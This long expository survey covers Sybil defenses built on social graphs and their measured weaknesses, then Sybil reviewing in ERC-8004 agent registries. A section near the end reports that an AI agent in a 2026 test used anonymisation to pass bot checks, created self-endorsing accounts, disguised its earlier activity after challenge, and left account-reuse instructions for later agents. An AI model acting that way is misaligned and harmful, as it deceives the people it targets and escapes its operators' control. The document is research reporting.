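Searching for the bottleneck directly is impractical. It requires a map of the whole network, and no known algorithm can quickly find the cut with the fewest links per account it separates. SybilGuard uses random walks instead, which members can carry out by passing messages to their friends.

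These walks follow a random link at each step for a fixed number of steps, without stopping early or returning to a seed. After enough steps, a walk's position hardly depends on where it started. The walk is then equally likely to cross any link in either direction, so a member with twice as many links gets twice as many visits.

The mixing time is the number of steps needed to bring the distribution of a walk's position within a chosen distance of this long-run distribution, wherever the walk starts. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of members. For a network of *n* members, the proofs use a distance of about 1/*n*. A network is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only in proportion to log *n*, which doubles when a network grows from a thousand members to a million.

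Suppose 1,000 honest members have ten links each. Mallory creates 1,000 fakes, also with ten links each, and obtains five attack edges. In the long run, a random walk would spend half its time among the fakes. But a step from an honest member crosses an attack edge only about once in 2,000 times, so after 700 steps, about a quarter of the walks that started at honest members would be among the fakes. A well-connected network of 2,000 honest people could mix within a few dozen steps.

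The schemes use walks that are long enough to spread through the honest region but usually too short to reach an attack edge, so they don't have to measure this delay. Yu and colleagues prove that a walk of *w* steps from a random honest member crosses one of *g* attack edges with probability at most *gw*/*n*. This is because, if all *n* honest members start one walk at the same time, on average at most one walk crosses each link in each direction at each step. On average, then, at most *gw* of the *n* walks cross an attack edge.

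### SybilGuard's merging routes

With ordinary random walks, Mallory's fakes could send any number of separate walks across the same attack edge. SybilGuard prevents this by having each member choose random directions once and keep them.

B has links to the founder, C and D. B might send any route from the founder to D, any route from D to C, and any route from C to the founder. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from then on. Every incoming link leads to a different outgoing link, so routes can also be traced backwards. A route that leaves B for D can only have come from the founder.

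Each member starts a route of *w* steps along each of their links and registers a public key with everyone on it. For every link, a member keeps a table with *w* numbered entries. Entry 1 holds the key of the neighbour whose route arrives on its first step, entry 2 the key of the member whose route arrives on its second, and so on. Because the directions are fixed, exactly one route belongs in each entry.

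To judge a candidate, a member (the verifier) compares its own routes with the candidate's. If one of the verifier's routes crosses one of the candidate's, the verifier asks the member at the crossing whether the candidate's key is in the table. If it is, that route counts in the candidate's favor. The verifier accepts the candidate if at least half of the verifier's routes count in the candidate's favor.

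Honest members' routes usually cross because of the birthday paradox, which makes two people in a small group surprisingly likely to share a birthday. If two people each pick 1,732 random names from a list of a million, they have at least one name in common about 95% of the time. In a network of *n* members, each route needs to include around √*n* nearly independent members. Reaching each new one takes about log *n* steps, so a route length proportional to √*n* × log *n* is enough. In the simulated network of a million members, single routes needed 1,906 steps to cross 95% of the time.

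Routes from Mallory's fakes can reach the verifier's honest routes only by crossing an attack edge. Routes that cross the same edge merge and can differ only in how many steps they have left, so the member at the crossing has room for at most *w* fake keys from each attack edge. With *g* attack edges, a verifier whose routes mostly stay in the honest region accepts at most *gw* fakes.

Mallory can also corrupt only a limited number of table entries. She can fill all *w* entries in the table that D keeps for the link with M1. D adds an honest key at the top before passing the table on, so the next member gets at most *w* − 1 bad entries, the one after that gets at most *w* − 2, and so on. With *w* = 1,906, she can corrupt about 1.8 million entries through one attack edge. The simulated network, whose members averaged 24 links each, had about 46 billion entries in total.

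SybilGuard accepts O(√*n* log *n*) fakes per attack edge, meaning at most a constant times √*n* log *n* once the network is large enough. In the million-member network, the limit was nearly 2,000 per edge, so about 525 attack edges would let the fakes equal the honest members in number.

The guarantee fails if too many of the verifier's own routes enter Mallory's region, where she can make them cross the route of any fake. With 2,500 attack edges in the simulation, 99.8% of honest members had most of their routes stay in the honest region. The limit still held for those members, but it allowed 4.8 million fakes. Beyond about 15,000 attack edges, more than half of all routes crossed into Mallory's region, and SybilGuard no longer limited the number of fakes.

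### SybilLimit's short routes

In 2008, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long routes with thousands of short ones. In the million-member test, each member used 10,000 routes of ten steps. A member with 24 links can start only 24 different routes under one set of fixed directions, so SybilLimit creates thousands of independent sets and gives each member one route per set.

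Only the last link of each route counts. The candidate registers a key there, and the verifier accepts the candidate if they share at least one last link, subject to a further condition described below. Comparing links instead of members makes the proof easier because a long enough walk is equally likely to end on any link, even if some members have far more friends than others. In the test network, which had about 22 million links counting each direction separately, two honest members with 10,000 random last links each would share at least one about 99% of the time.

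One attack edge now gives Mallory at most ten bad entries in each set of directions, or 100,000 altogether. Her best strategy is to register a different fake in each. But she cannot aim these entries at a verifier whose routes stay in the honest region, because the verifier's last links are random. On average, the number of matches is at most

10,000 × 100,000 ÷ 22 million ≈ 46 per attack edge.

The size of the network largely cancels out of this calculation. The number of routes per member has to grow with the square root of the number of links, so the product of two such numbers divided by the number of links is constant. The remaining factor is the route length, which grows with log *n* in a fast-mixing network.

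With so many routes, the verifier will probably have a few that enter Mallory's region, and Mallory can make those routes match any number of fakes. SybilLimit therefore adds a balance condition, which limits how many candidates the verifier can accept through each last link. Each accepted candidate counts towards whichever shared link has the fewest so far, and the verifier rejects a candidate who would push that link too far above the average.

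Suppose Mallory has 100 attack edges. By the *gw*/*n* formula, on average at most ten of the verifier's 10,000 routes enter her region. If the verifier has accepted all million honest members, the last links average about 100 candidates each. The tests set the limit for each link at four times the average, or about 400, so ten bad routes could let in about 4,000 fakes. Those fakes raise the average by 0.4 and the limit by 1.6, so Mallory cannot keep raising the limit by adding more.

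Members also have to choose how many routes to use without knowing the size of the honest network. Each verifier picks a test group by taking short random walks, which mostly end at honest members. The verifier then keeps doubling the number of routes until SybilLimit accepts about 95% of the group. Mallory could create false matches to make the verifier stop too early. But she can't tell which honest members are in the group, so she would have to help other honest candidates get accepted too.

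The main theorem covers any network whose honest part is fast mixing, as long as the number of attack edges is small compared with *n*/log *n*. Almost every honest member will then, with high probability, accept almost all other honest members and only O(log *n*) fakes per attack edge. The exceptions are mostly members close to attack edges, such as someone with nine fake friends and one honest one, who is effectively in Mallory's part of the network.

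The theorem doesn't specify the constant behind O(log *n*), so the practical limit has to be estimated by simulation. In the million-member network, SybilLimit accepted about ten fakes per attack edge, nearly 200 times fewer than SybilGuard. An attacker would need about 100,000 attack edges to get as many fakes accepted as there are honest members. *Toward an Optimal Social Network Defense Against Sybil Attacks*, an earlier announcement by Yu, Gibbons and Kaminsky, had predicted that the scheme would tolerate about 2.5 million attack edges. The difference illustrates how unreliable it is to estimate practical limits from the growth rate alone.

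SybilLimit's guarantee weakens gradually as the honest part of the network mixes more slowly. Yu explains in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks* that if the honest part has a mixing time of *t*, SybilLimit accepts O(*t*) fakes per attack edge and tolerates well below *n*/*t* attack edges. A network that mixes ten times more slowly therefore lets in about ten times as many fakes, if the scheme lengthens its routes to match. With the original short routes, the scheme would reject more honest members instead.

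### Why some fakes always get in

Levien and Aiken's copying argument applies here too. A method that uses only the graph and accepts honest newcomers with a single friend on the forum must also accept one fake for each person Mallory fools.

Requiring newcomers to have more links doesn't solve the problem. Mallory can create six fakes, link them all to one another, and connect one of them to D. Each fake then has at least five links, and the group looks like six colleagues, only one of whom knows anyone else on the forum.

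Yu and colleagues prove a general version for methods that rely on mixing time. An attacker can add a fixed number of fakes behind each attack edge of any fast-mixing honest network, and the whole network will still be fast mixing. The number can be one, six or 100, provided it doesn't grow with the network. A walk needs only a little longer to reach these small groups, so its behaviour doesn't reveal them.

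At least a constant number of fakes per attack edge is therefore unavoidable. SybilLimit's bound is O(log *n*), which is why Yu and colleagues describe it as within a factor of log *n* of optimal. A method could still do better by using information other than mixing time, or by rejecting honest people who are only weakly connected to the rest of the network.

### GateKeeper's tickets

GateKeeper improves on SybilLimit's bound when there are few attack edges. In Yu's description, the verifier first uses random walks to choose several members as starting points. Each starting point receives a number of tickets proportional to the size of the network and passes them outwards. Every member who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest equally among their friends who are one step further from the starting point. The verifier accepts a candidate who receives tickets from enough of the starting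 points.

If D receives 100 tickets and has five friends further out, including M1, about 20 tickets go to M1. Mallory can divide those among 20 fakes but can't create more tickets. A starting point close to D may send Mallory many tickets, but a fake also needs tickets from other starting points, most of which will probably be further away.

With *k* attack edges, GateKeeper accepts O(log *k*) fakes per attack edge, provided *k* is at most around *n*/log *n*. If Mallory has a fixed number of attack edges, this limit stays the same as the honest network grows, whereas SybilLimit's grows with log *n*. When *k* is close to its maximum, the two limits are about equally strong.

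In return, GateKeeper needs a stronger assumption, that the honest network is balanced as well as fast mixing. Balance is defined by searching outwards from each honest member in turn, one step at a time, until the search has reached half the honest members. The network is balanced if almost every honest member appears in at least a fixed share of these searches. This excludes networks in which many members are on the outskirts and few searches reach them, because tickets would often run out before getting that far.

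Yu knew of theoretical models of social networks that mix fast, but knew of no similar support for the balance assumption. In experiments with 60 attack edges and networks of about 500,000 members, GateKeeper accepted far fewer fakes than SybilLimit while rejecting the same share of honest members. Because GateKeeper adds the balance assumption, the proof of a minimum number of fakes per attack edge doesn't automatically apply to it.

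### SumUp's limit on votes

A website that ranks articles by votes only has to limit how many fake votes it counts for each article, without deciding which accounts are real. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) uses the fact that only a small share of members usually vote on any one item.

The SumUp system chooses a trusted member as the vote collector and treats votes as a flow through the network. If every link could carry only one vote, each attack edge would let in at most one fake vote. But a collector with ten friends could then receive only ten votes in total, so the links near the collector need a higher capacity, as in Advogato.

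SumUp gives the collector *C* tickets, roughly as many as the votes it expects. The collector passes them outwards, each member keeps one, and every link gets a capacity of one plus the number of tickets that crossed it. The tickets soon run out, so only links in a small area around the collector can carry more than one vote. An attack edge outside that area can carry only one vote, however many fakes are behind it.

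Tran and colleagues prove that the average is close to one fake vote per attack edge if the attack edges are placed at random. A random attack edge is more likely to be far from the collector, where there are more members, but the tickets per link fall at least as fast as the number of members rises. These effects cancel, so each distance adds at most *C*/*n* to the average capacity, which is 0.001 with 1,000 tickets and a million members. If the number of members at least doubles with each step outwards, the tickets run out after about ten steps, so the average is around 1.01 votes per attack edge.

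This proof assumes that no member has more than a fixed number of links and that the network is an expander, meaning that every large group has many links to people outside it. Tran and colleagues write the limit as 1 + *o*(1), where *o*(1) shrinks towards zero as the network grows. The result holds if the number of voters grows more slowly than the network. If everybody votes, the limit rises to O(log *n*), the same as SybilLimit's.

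An unlucky collector can also do much worse than the average. In one simulation, one of the collector's four links was an attack edge, and when 400 honest members voted on an item, the attacker cast 800 votes. If the collector reports fake votes, SumUp lowers the capacity of the links those votes used and eventually removes those links. After the first report, the attacker's total fell to 97.

SumUp also helped find suspicious votes on the news site Digg. For about 800 articles that Digg had promoted as popular, SumUp counted fewer than half the votes. Tran and colleagues inspected 30 of these articles and found possible signs of an attack in about half, most often a large share of votes from accounts created on the day the article appeared. Nobody had an independent record of which votes were fake, so this doesn't show how many attacks SumUp missed.

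### One hundred attack edges

Suppose Mallory has 100 attack edges in a network of a million honest members. SybilGuard's limit is 100 × 1,906, or 190,600 fakes, which would be 16% of all the accounts a verifier accepts. At the rate measured in the simulation, SybilLimit accepts about 1,000, or 0.1%. The two calculations above give a looser limit of roughly 8,600, with 4,600 fakes matching the verifier's honest routes and 4,000 getting in through the bad ones.

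GateKeeper's proof doesn't give an exact number either. The logarithm of 100 is a third of the logarithm of a million, so if the hidden constants were the same, GateKeeper would accept about a third as many fakes as SybilLimit. SumUp would count about 100 fake votes on each item.

| Scheme | Limit per attack edge | Number of attack edges | Assumption about the honest network | With 100 attack edges and a million honest members |
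|---|---|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | O(√*n* log *n*) fakes | Well below √*n*/log *n* | Fast mixing | Up to 190,600 fakes |
| SybilLimit | O(log *n*) fakes | Well below *n*/log *n* | Fast mixing | About 1,000 fakes |
| GateKeeper | O(log *k*) fakes for *k* attack edges | At most around *n*/log *n* | Fast mixing and balanced | About 330 fakes, if the constants match SybilLimit's |
| SumUp | 1 + *o*(1) votes per item, on average | Few enough to be mostly far from the collector | Expander in which few members vote | About 100 votes per item |
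| Best possible using mixing time alone | At least a constant | Any | Fast mixing | At least 100 fakes |

Tran and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 100 attack edges in a network of 446,000 YouTube users. SybilLimit accepted about 30 fakes per attack edge, three times as many as in the million-member simulation. SumUp counted about one vote per attack edge when fewer than a tenth of honest members voted.

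Whether these limits are low enough depends on the use. Many methods for reaching agreement among computers work only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. With a million honest members, 500,000 fakes would reach that threshold. Mallory would need about 260 attack edges under SybilGuard and about 50,000 under SybilLimit. But if only 80 honest members vote on an article, Mallory could outvote them with 100 attack edges, even under SumUp.

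## Do real social networks meet the conditions of the proofs?

SybilGuard and its successors limit how many fakes get in through each attack edge, so the total also depends on how many attack edges Mallory can get. The proofs assume that attack edges are scarce, that honest members form a single region in which random walks spread quickly, and that the network doesn't change while a scheme runs. Tests since 2010 have cast doubt on all these assumptions.

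### How quickly do real networks mix?

SybilGuard's tests used only a synthetic network. For SybilLimit, Yu and colleagues added data from the social sites Friendster and LiveJournal, and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, where a link joins two co-authors. They ran SybilLimit with routes of 10 or 15 steps and checked that it worked, but they didn't measure how long these networks take to mix.

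In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), Mohaisen, Yun and Kim measured 15 networks directly. One of their methods uses a number μ between zero and one, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of step probabilities. The closer μ is to one, the longer a walk's position depends on its starting point. The number of steps needed to come within a distance ε of the long-run distribution is at least

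μ / (2(1 − μ)) × ln(1/(2ε)).

For DBLP, μ is about 0.9975, so a walk needs at least 320 steps to come within 0.1 of its stationary distribution. It needs at least 2,500 to come within 1/*n*, the distance used in the proofs. A walk on LiveJournal needs roughly 1,500 to 2,500 steps even for a distance of 0.1. But for a network of votes among Wikipedia users, the same formula gives a minimum of only about seven steps.

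These figures describe the worst starting point, and most walks spread faster. In a sample of a million Facebook users, walks from the best tenth of starting points came within 0.00001 of the stationary distribution after 100 steps, while the worst-case calculation gave 0.01. Mohaisen and colleagues suspect that the schemes can work with a distance larger than 1/*n*, which would help explain why SybilLimit's tests succeeded. Even so, 10 or 15 steps were too few for most starting points in the co-authorship networks they examined in full.

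SybilLimit also succeeded partly because Yu and colleagues had first removed members with fewer than five links, repeating this until every remaining member had at least five. Such trimming makes a network mix faster, but it cut DBLP from 614,981 members to 145,497. On the small graph of the programmers' forum, it would remove all five honest members and keep Mallory's six fakes, because each fake is linked to the other five.

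In the million-member simulation, SybilLimit uses routes of ten steps and accepts about ten fakes per attack edge. If the routes had to be 300 steps long, it would accept about 300 per edge, and Mallory would need roughly 3,300 attack edges, instead of 100,000, to get as many fakes accepted as there are honest members. Longer routes are also more likely to enter her region. With 1,000 attack edges, the upper limit on that chance rises from 1% to 30% per route.

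Mohaisen and colleagues noticed that networks whose links require people to know each other, such as co-authorship, tended to mix slowly. Facebook and the Wikipedia votes mixed faster, but people form those links more casually, so attack edges are probably easier to get. LiveJournal is an exception, because its links don't require people to have met, yet it mixed the slowest of all. Still, a designer who chooses a network because it mixes quickly may have to accept more attack edges.

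### Honest members in several communities

A network mixes slowly when it consists of close-knit communities with few links between them. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010), Viswanath, Post and colleagues studied how such communities affect SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and SybilInfer, which uses random walks to estimate each member's probability of being honest. Each scheme has settings that control how strict it is. In every case they tried, relaxing these settings made the scheme accept more members without rejecting any it had accepted before. Each scheme therefore ranks everyone, and its settings determine only how far down the ranking it accepts members.

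One test used a network of two honest communities, each with 256 members, with a few links between them and no fake accounts. When each scheme started from a seed in one community and accepted its 256 top-ranked members, all four accepted nearly the same people, the members of the seed's own community. The rankings were much less similar in how they ordered members within each community. The same pattern appeared among 514 graduate students on Facebook and in a co-authorship network of astrophysicists.

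The schemes thus rank members by how well they are connected to the seed's community, and an honest community far from the seed can look like a group of fakes. To measure the effect, Viswanath and colleagues took a network of 512 honest members and rearranged its links, keeping each member's number of links the same, until only five links joined its two halves. At each stage, they attached 256 fakes through 40 random attack edges and calculated the chance that a scheme would rank a random honest member above a random fake. A random ranking would score 0.5.

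All the schemes were much more accurate in the early networks than in the final ones, where their accuracy was close to 0.5. In the final networks, the fakes had eight times as many links to honest members as the two honest halves had to each other. Across eight real networks, the schemes similarly tended to be less accurate where communities were stronger (a correlation of −0.81). Advogato's graph was one of the eight and had the second-weakest communities.

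These results don't contradict the theorems. The tests on real networks had fewer than two fakes per attack edge, and SybilLimit's theorem doesn't guarantee that so few will be excluded. But the results show that a scheme operating within its limit may still be unable to tell fakes from honest outsiders.

Mallory can also choose where to place her attack edges. Viswanath and colleagues kept the number of attack edges the same but moved them closer to the seed. Accuracy fell, and among the Facebook students it dropped well below 0.5, meaning the schemes tended to rank fakes above honest members. SybilLimit's theorem excludes some honest members near attack edges. If Mallory knows which member a site uses as its seed, she can try to make that member one of those excluded. If she succeeds, the limit per attack edge no longer protects anyone who relies on the seed.

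### Protecting the verifier's own community

*SoK* (2013), a survey of these schemes by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, proposes that a scheme should give each honest member a list of people to trust, drawn from that member's own community. This is a more modest goal than classifying everyone. Such a list would suit someone who needs a few hundred reliable partners for storing files, but not a site that has to decide about every applicant.

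Their preferred method computes a seeded PageRank and divides each member's score by that member's number of links. Without the division, a fake member with many links could outrank an honest member with fewer.

Suppose the seed's community has *s* members and a mixing time of τ, and far fewer than *s*/τ links connect it to everyone else, honest or not. Alvisi and colleagues prove that if the walk returns to the seed with probability 1/(10τ) at each step, the first *s* places in the ranking go almost entirely to members of the community. This holds for most seeds in the community, provided the number of links per member in the honest network follows a power law, with many members having few links and a few having very many.

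The condition on outside links is hard to meet. A community of 10,000 with a mixing time of 20 would need to have far fewer than 500 links to the outside, so at least 95% of its members would have no friends elsewhere. The return probability would be 0.005, and under Ruderman's limit the fakes could then have as much as 199 times the confused nodes' original score, so the protection comes mainly from having few outside links.

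Alvisi and colleagues tested the new method on a Facebook network of 63,392 people. The simulated attacker copied the whole network and proposed as many links between the copy and the original as there were links in the original. Honest members accepted each proposal with a fixed probability. The new method did about as well at a 5% acceptance rate as SybilLimit did at 1%, so it could handle roughly five times as many attack edges.

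Other ways of finding a community can fail badly. Viswanath and colleagues tried one that starts with the seed and repeatedly adds whichever neighbour leaves the group with the lowest proportion of links to outsiders. In their tests, it worked about as well as the specialised schemes. But Alvisi and colleagues found that Mallory can defeat it with two attack edges to the seed if each of the seed's honest friends has at least four links. She arranges her fakes in a strip, linking each one to the two before it and the two after it, and the method then adds every fake, however long the strip is.

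Protecting one community also leaves honest people in other communities unclassified. SybilRank, a scheme by Cao and colleagues, addresses this by using seeds in different communities. Alvisi and colleagues considered its practical results encouraging but warned that a seed that happened to be near the fakes could push some of them to the top of the combined ranking.

### What does an attack edge cost?

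According to Alvisi and colleagues, Cao's group used SybilRank on the social network Tuenti and found large clusters of fakes with few links to honest users, as the schemes assume. The group also found other fakes but could not disclose how many. On Renren, a Chinese social network, Yang and colleagues found by contrast that the fakes were mostly isolated from one another and that each had many honest friends.

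Alvisi and colleagues simulated the Renren pattern on their Facebook network. The probability of ranking a random honest member above a random fake was 0.49 for GateKeeper, 0.45 for SybilLimit, 0.44 for SybilGuard and 0.37 for their own method. All four did worse than a random ranking, which would score 0.5. A limit on accepted fakes per attack edge provides no protection here, because every fake has several attack edges of its own.

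Those friendships may have been easy to obtain. *Thank You For Being A Friend* (Koll, Schwarzmaier and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment by Boshmaf and colleagues in which automated accounts sent friend requests on Facebook. About 20% of people accepted when they had no friends in common with the account. The rate more than doubled with two mutual friends and reached about 70% with more. In another experiment, carefully designed fake accounts had success rates of up to 90%.

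If users accept 20% of her requests, Mallory needs five requests per attack edge, or 500,000 requests for the 100,000 attack edges that would let her match the honest members in SybilLimit's simulation. If each fake account can send 50 requests before the site blocks it, she needs 10,000 accounts. Koll and colleagues report prices of $0.02 to $0.10 per account, so these would cost $200 to $1,000. This excludes the cost of making the profiles convincing, and sites have had years to improve their checks since then.

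With enough attack edges, the bottleneck disappears. Alvisi and colleagues estimated the conductance of their Facebook network, which measures how narrow its tightest bottleneck is. Conductance was 0.020 before the attack and fell to 0.005 when the attacker had 8,119 attack edges, a drop that a scheme could detect. With 81,434 attack edges, it was 0.020 again. That is about 1.3 attack edges per honest member, which would take between six and seven friend requests per member if 20% were accepted.

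However, SybilGuard never proposed relying on such friendships, and few people would exchange a secret key with a stranger who had sent them a friend request. The field studies therefore show that a site's public list of friends is a poor trust graph, but not how easily an attacker could obtain the stronger links that SybilGuard relies on. Mohaisen's measurements do suggest, though, that a network of these stronger links might mix slowly.

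### Adding data about behaviour

A site can also look at how accounts make friends. Yang and colleagues suggested reporting any Renren account if people accepted fewer than half its friend requests and fewer than 1% of the possible pairs among its friends were friends with each other. This rule caught more than 98% of the fakes and wrongly reported fewer than 0.5% of honest users.

Mallory can improve both figures by having her fakes befriend each other, but Alvisi and colleagues point out that this may let the schemes based on random walks detect them. If strangers accept 10% of a fake's requests, ten requests bring it one friend and nine refusals. To reach an acceptance rate of 50%, it needs eight more acceptances from other fakes, which puts it in a cluster with relatively few attack edges. Mutual friends can raise the acceptance rate among strangers to 70%, and the fake then needs no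 help from other fakes.

Koll and colleagues tested three schemes that combine a trust graph with behavioural data:

- Integro predicts which honest members are likely to accept requests from fakes and gives their links less weight.
- VoteTrust treats accepted requests as votes for an account and refusals as votes against it.
- SybilFrame estimates how likely each account is to be fake, and how likely each link is to join two accounts of the same kind.

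In an attack simulated by Koll and colleagues, a fake account sends friend requests at random until somebody accepts. It then sends requests to that person's friends, who now have a friend in common with it, and continues through the friends of anyone who accepts. None of the three schemes could reliably detect these fakes in a Facebook network of 4,039 people. VoteTrust did best, but catching every fake would have meant wrongly reporting about 30% of honest users, and still about 10% when the researchers lowered the acceptance rates to between 10% and 50%.

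Integro is weak against isolated fakes. If all of a fake's links go to likely victims and have a tenth of the normal weight, the fake receives a tenth of the trust. But Integro then divides this trust by the total weight of the fake's links, which is also a tenth of normal, so the fake's score is the same as it would be with normal weights.

SybilFrame's main problem was that its test for suspicious links missed 80% of attack edges. Koll and colleagues took this error rate from the scheme's designers because they lacked the original training data. When they assumed that the test caught 70% of attack edges instead of 20%, SybilFrame worked well. Behavioural data can therefore reduce the number of attack edges that count, but only if the site can recognise most of them.

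### Identities and links that change

The proofs for SybilGuard and its successors assume a fixed network. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (Liu, Gao et al., 2015) studies what happens when the attacker keeps changing it. The simplest attack is to delete old fakes and register new ones in their place. If one attack edge supports ten fakes at a time and the attacker replaces them daily, they will have used 300 identities after 30 days without ever exceeding the limit of ten. Blocking an account that misbehaves then achieves little, and a month-long poll that checks identities only when people vote could count all 300.

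The same trick defeats SybilLimit's balance condition, because its limit on candidates per last link rises with the average across all last links. Mallory registers fakes at honest last links, gets the verifier to accept them, then replaces them with new ones. The verifier's counts still include the old fakes, so the average rises with every round. The higher limit also lets her bring in more fakes through last links in her own region, where she can register as many as she likes.

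Liu, Gao and colleagues simulated this attack on a network of 46,952 Facebook users, linked by their interactions. The attacker controlled ten accounts with 80 attack edges in total. With each round of the attack, the verifier could accept more fake accounts at one time. SybilLimit's theorem is still correct for a fixed network, but under this attack there is no limit on the number of fakes accepted per attack edge.

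Mallory can also move her attack edges. Liu, Gao and colleagues assume that each one takes time or money to maintain, such as time spent chatting with the victim or money spent running a chatbot. If she has $1,000 a month and each edge costs $10, she can maintain 100 of them. She can let those far from the seed lapse and spend the money on new ones closer to it. In a simulation with 1,000 honest members, 1,000 fakes and 100 attack edges, SybilInfer became less accurate over ten rounds as the fakes moved closer to the seed, even though half the honest members never accepted a fake.

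In some systems, an attacker keeps what she gained through an attack edge even after the edge is gone. In Persea, a network for storing and finding data, members give part of their address space to people they invite and can't reclaim it when the relationship ends. Mallory can therefore get space through one friendship, end that friendship and start another. In such a system, the limit has to be based on every attack edge she has ever had.

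### When an AI agent does the persuading

AI agents can now do much of the work of obtaining an attack edge. In the July 2026 cybersecurity test, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of an open-source project before trying to get its malicious code approved. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the agent used anonymisation tools to get past checks for bots, created several accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and endorsed its own work from accounts it controlled. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

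Endorsements among new fake identities would not affect a metric that starts from trusted seeds. The agent needed the maintainer's approval and was refused, so it did not get the attack edge that mattered. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI also found that one agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and followed those instructions. An attacker could therefore spread the work of building a convincing identity over several attempts.

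Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI (2026) attributed the incident partly to failures of alignment, meaning the model didn't reliably act as its operators intended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. An organisation could therefore run a Sybil attack without intending to.

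These were unusual conditions, and unsanctioned actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs. We also can't tell from one maintainer's refusal how often other people would refuse. But an agent can spend 34 hours on one target without anyone having to pay a person for that time, and an attacker can run many agents at once. If this made attack edges ten times cheaper, SybilLimit's limit on fakes per attack edge would stay the same, but Mallory could get ten times as many fakes accepted for the same money. With enough attack edges, she would exceed the number the theorem allows, and SybilLimit would no longer guarantee any limit.

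## What happens when AI agents rate one another in open markets?

AI agents can already hire and pay one another. A traveller's agent might pay a stranger's agent a cent for a weather forecast without anyone checking the seller first. Since January 2026, a standard called ERC-8004 has let agents register and rate each other on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). Anyone can open any number of accounts there, and almost any account can rate any agent. The system resembles the programmers' forum, except that it has no equivalent of the founder.

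### A register with no seed

ERC-8004 defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services, and the reputation registry stores ratings. The third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, was not yet running in May 2026, when Xiong, Li and colleagues collected their data. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) covers Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, which together had 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service.

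A rating consists of a number and two optional labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The standard sets no common scale, so some reviewers rate from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and some use the number to record an agent's revenue in dollars. An agent's owner and authorised operators may not rate it, but the software only compares account addresses, so an owner can rate the agent from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task.

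ERC-8004 warns that averaging everyone's ratings invites Sybil attacks. It lets those who read the ratings choose which reviewers to count, and other developers are expected to build systems that identify reliable reviewers. The standard therefore supplies a graph of endorsements but no seed or trust metric.

A plain average is very easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating can move the average to any target τ, provided its value is

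(*n* + 1)τ − *nm*.

The registry accepts ratings with up to 38 digits. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 prevents this, but an attacker can still add several perfect ratings. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to τ takes *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one. The median cost of a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base whose income the researchers could identify, the median income was $0.70, about 259 times the median cost of a rating there.

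### Tracing who paid for the reviewers

A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers as Sybils if their funding led back to the same source, even on different blockchains. They did not count funding from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, because many unrelated people may use the same one.

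| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with flagged ratings | Rated agents with no other ratings | Median change in other agents' scores after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 26.4% | 15.8% | −11.0 points |
| BSC | 59.2% | 81.4% | 77.9% | +9.1 points |
| Base | 90.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% | +0.2 points |

The last column covers agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings.

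On Ethereum, flagged ratings were most common among the agents that buyers were most likely to choose. Of the 253 rated agents with a valid file and a service to offer, 81% had flagged ratings. When Xiong and colleagues removed those ratings, 61 agents had none left, and the median score of the other 144 fell by 15.9 points.

On Base, the reviewers seem to have rated whatever agents the register listed. Agents with no file were slightly more likely to have flagged ratings than agents that offered a service. On BSC, a group of 20 reviewers submitted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, almost three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. Most of their scores were 70, which helps explain why removing flagged ratings tended to raise scores there.

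A shared source of funds doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts, because a currency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from a single account. But if the method made an exception for exchanges, attackers could fund their accounts through one to avoid detection. The figures are therefore estimates of coordinated reviewing and may be too high or too low.

Some groups of accounts are hard to explain except as Sybil attacks. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the accounts was active afterwards. Xiong and colleagues found this group through a separate search because their main method ignores funding from contracts.

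Asking reviewers to declare a payment doesn't help unless somebody checks the declaration. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry verify payments itself, use the median rating instead of the average, and limit the influence of each funding source.

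### Sellers that similar buyers have paid

A verified payment is harder to fake than a rating, but Mallory can still pay herself. If her account M1 pays her account N a thousand dollars, she loses only the transaction fee. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose a way to make such payments useless unless she also pays someone else. They did this work at Circle, which issues USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Most payments in their data are in USDC.

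The data come from x402, a protocol that lets a website quote a price and an agent pay it automatically. They cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, over 157 days in 2026. The median payment was one cent.

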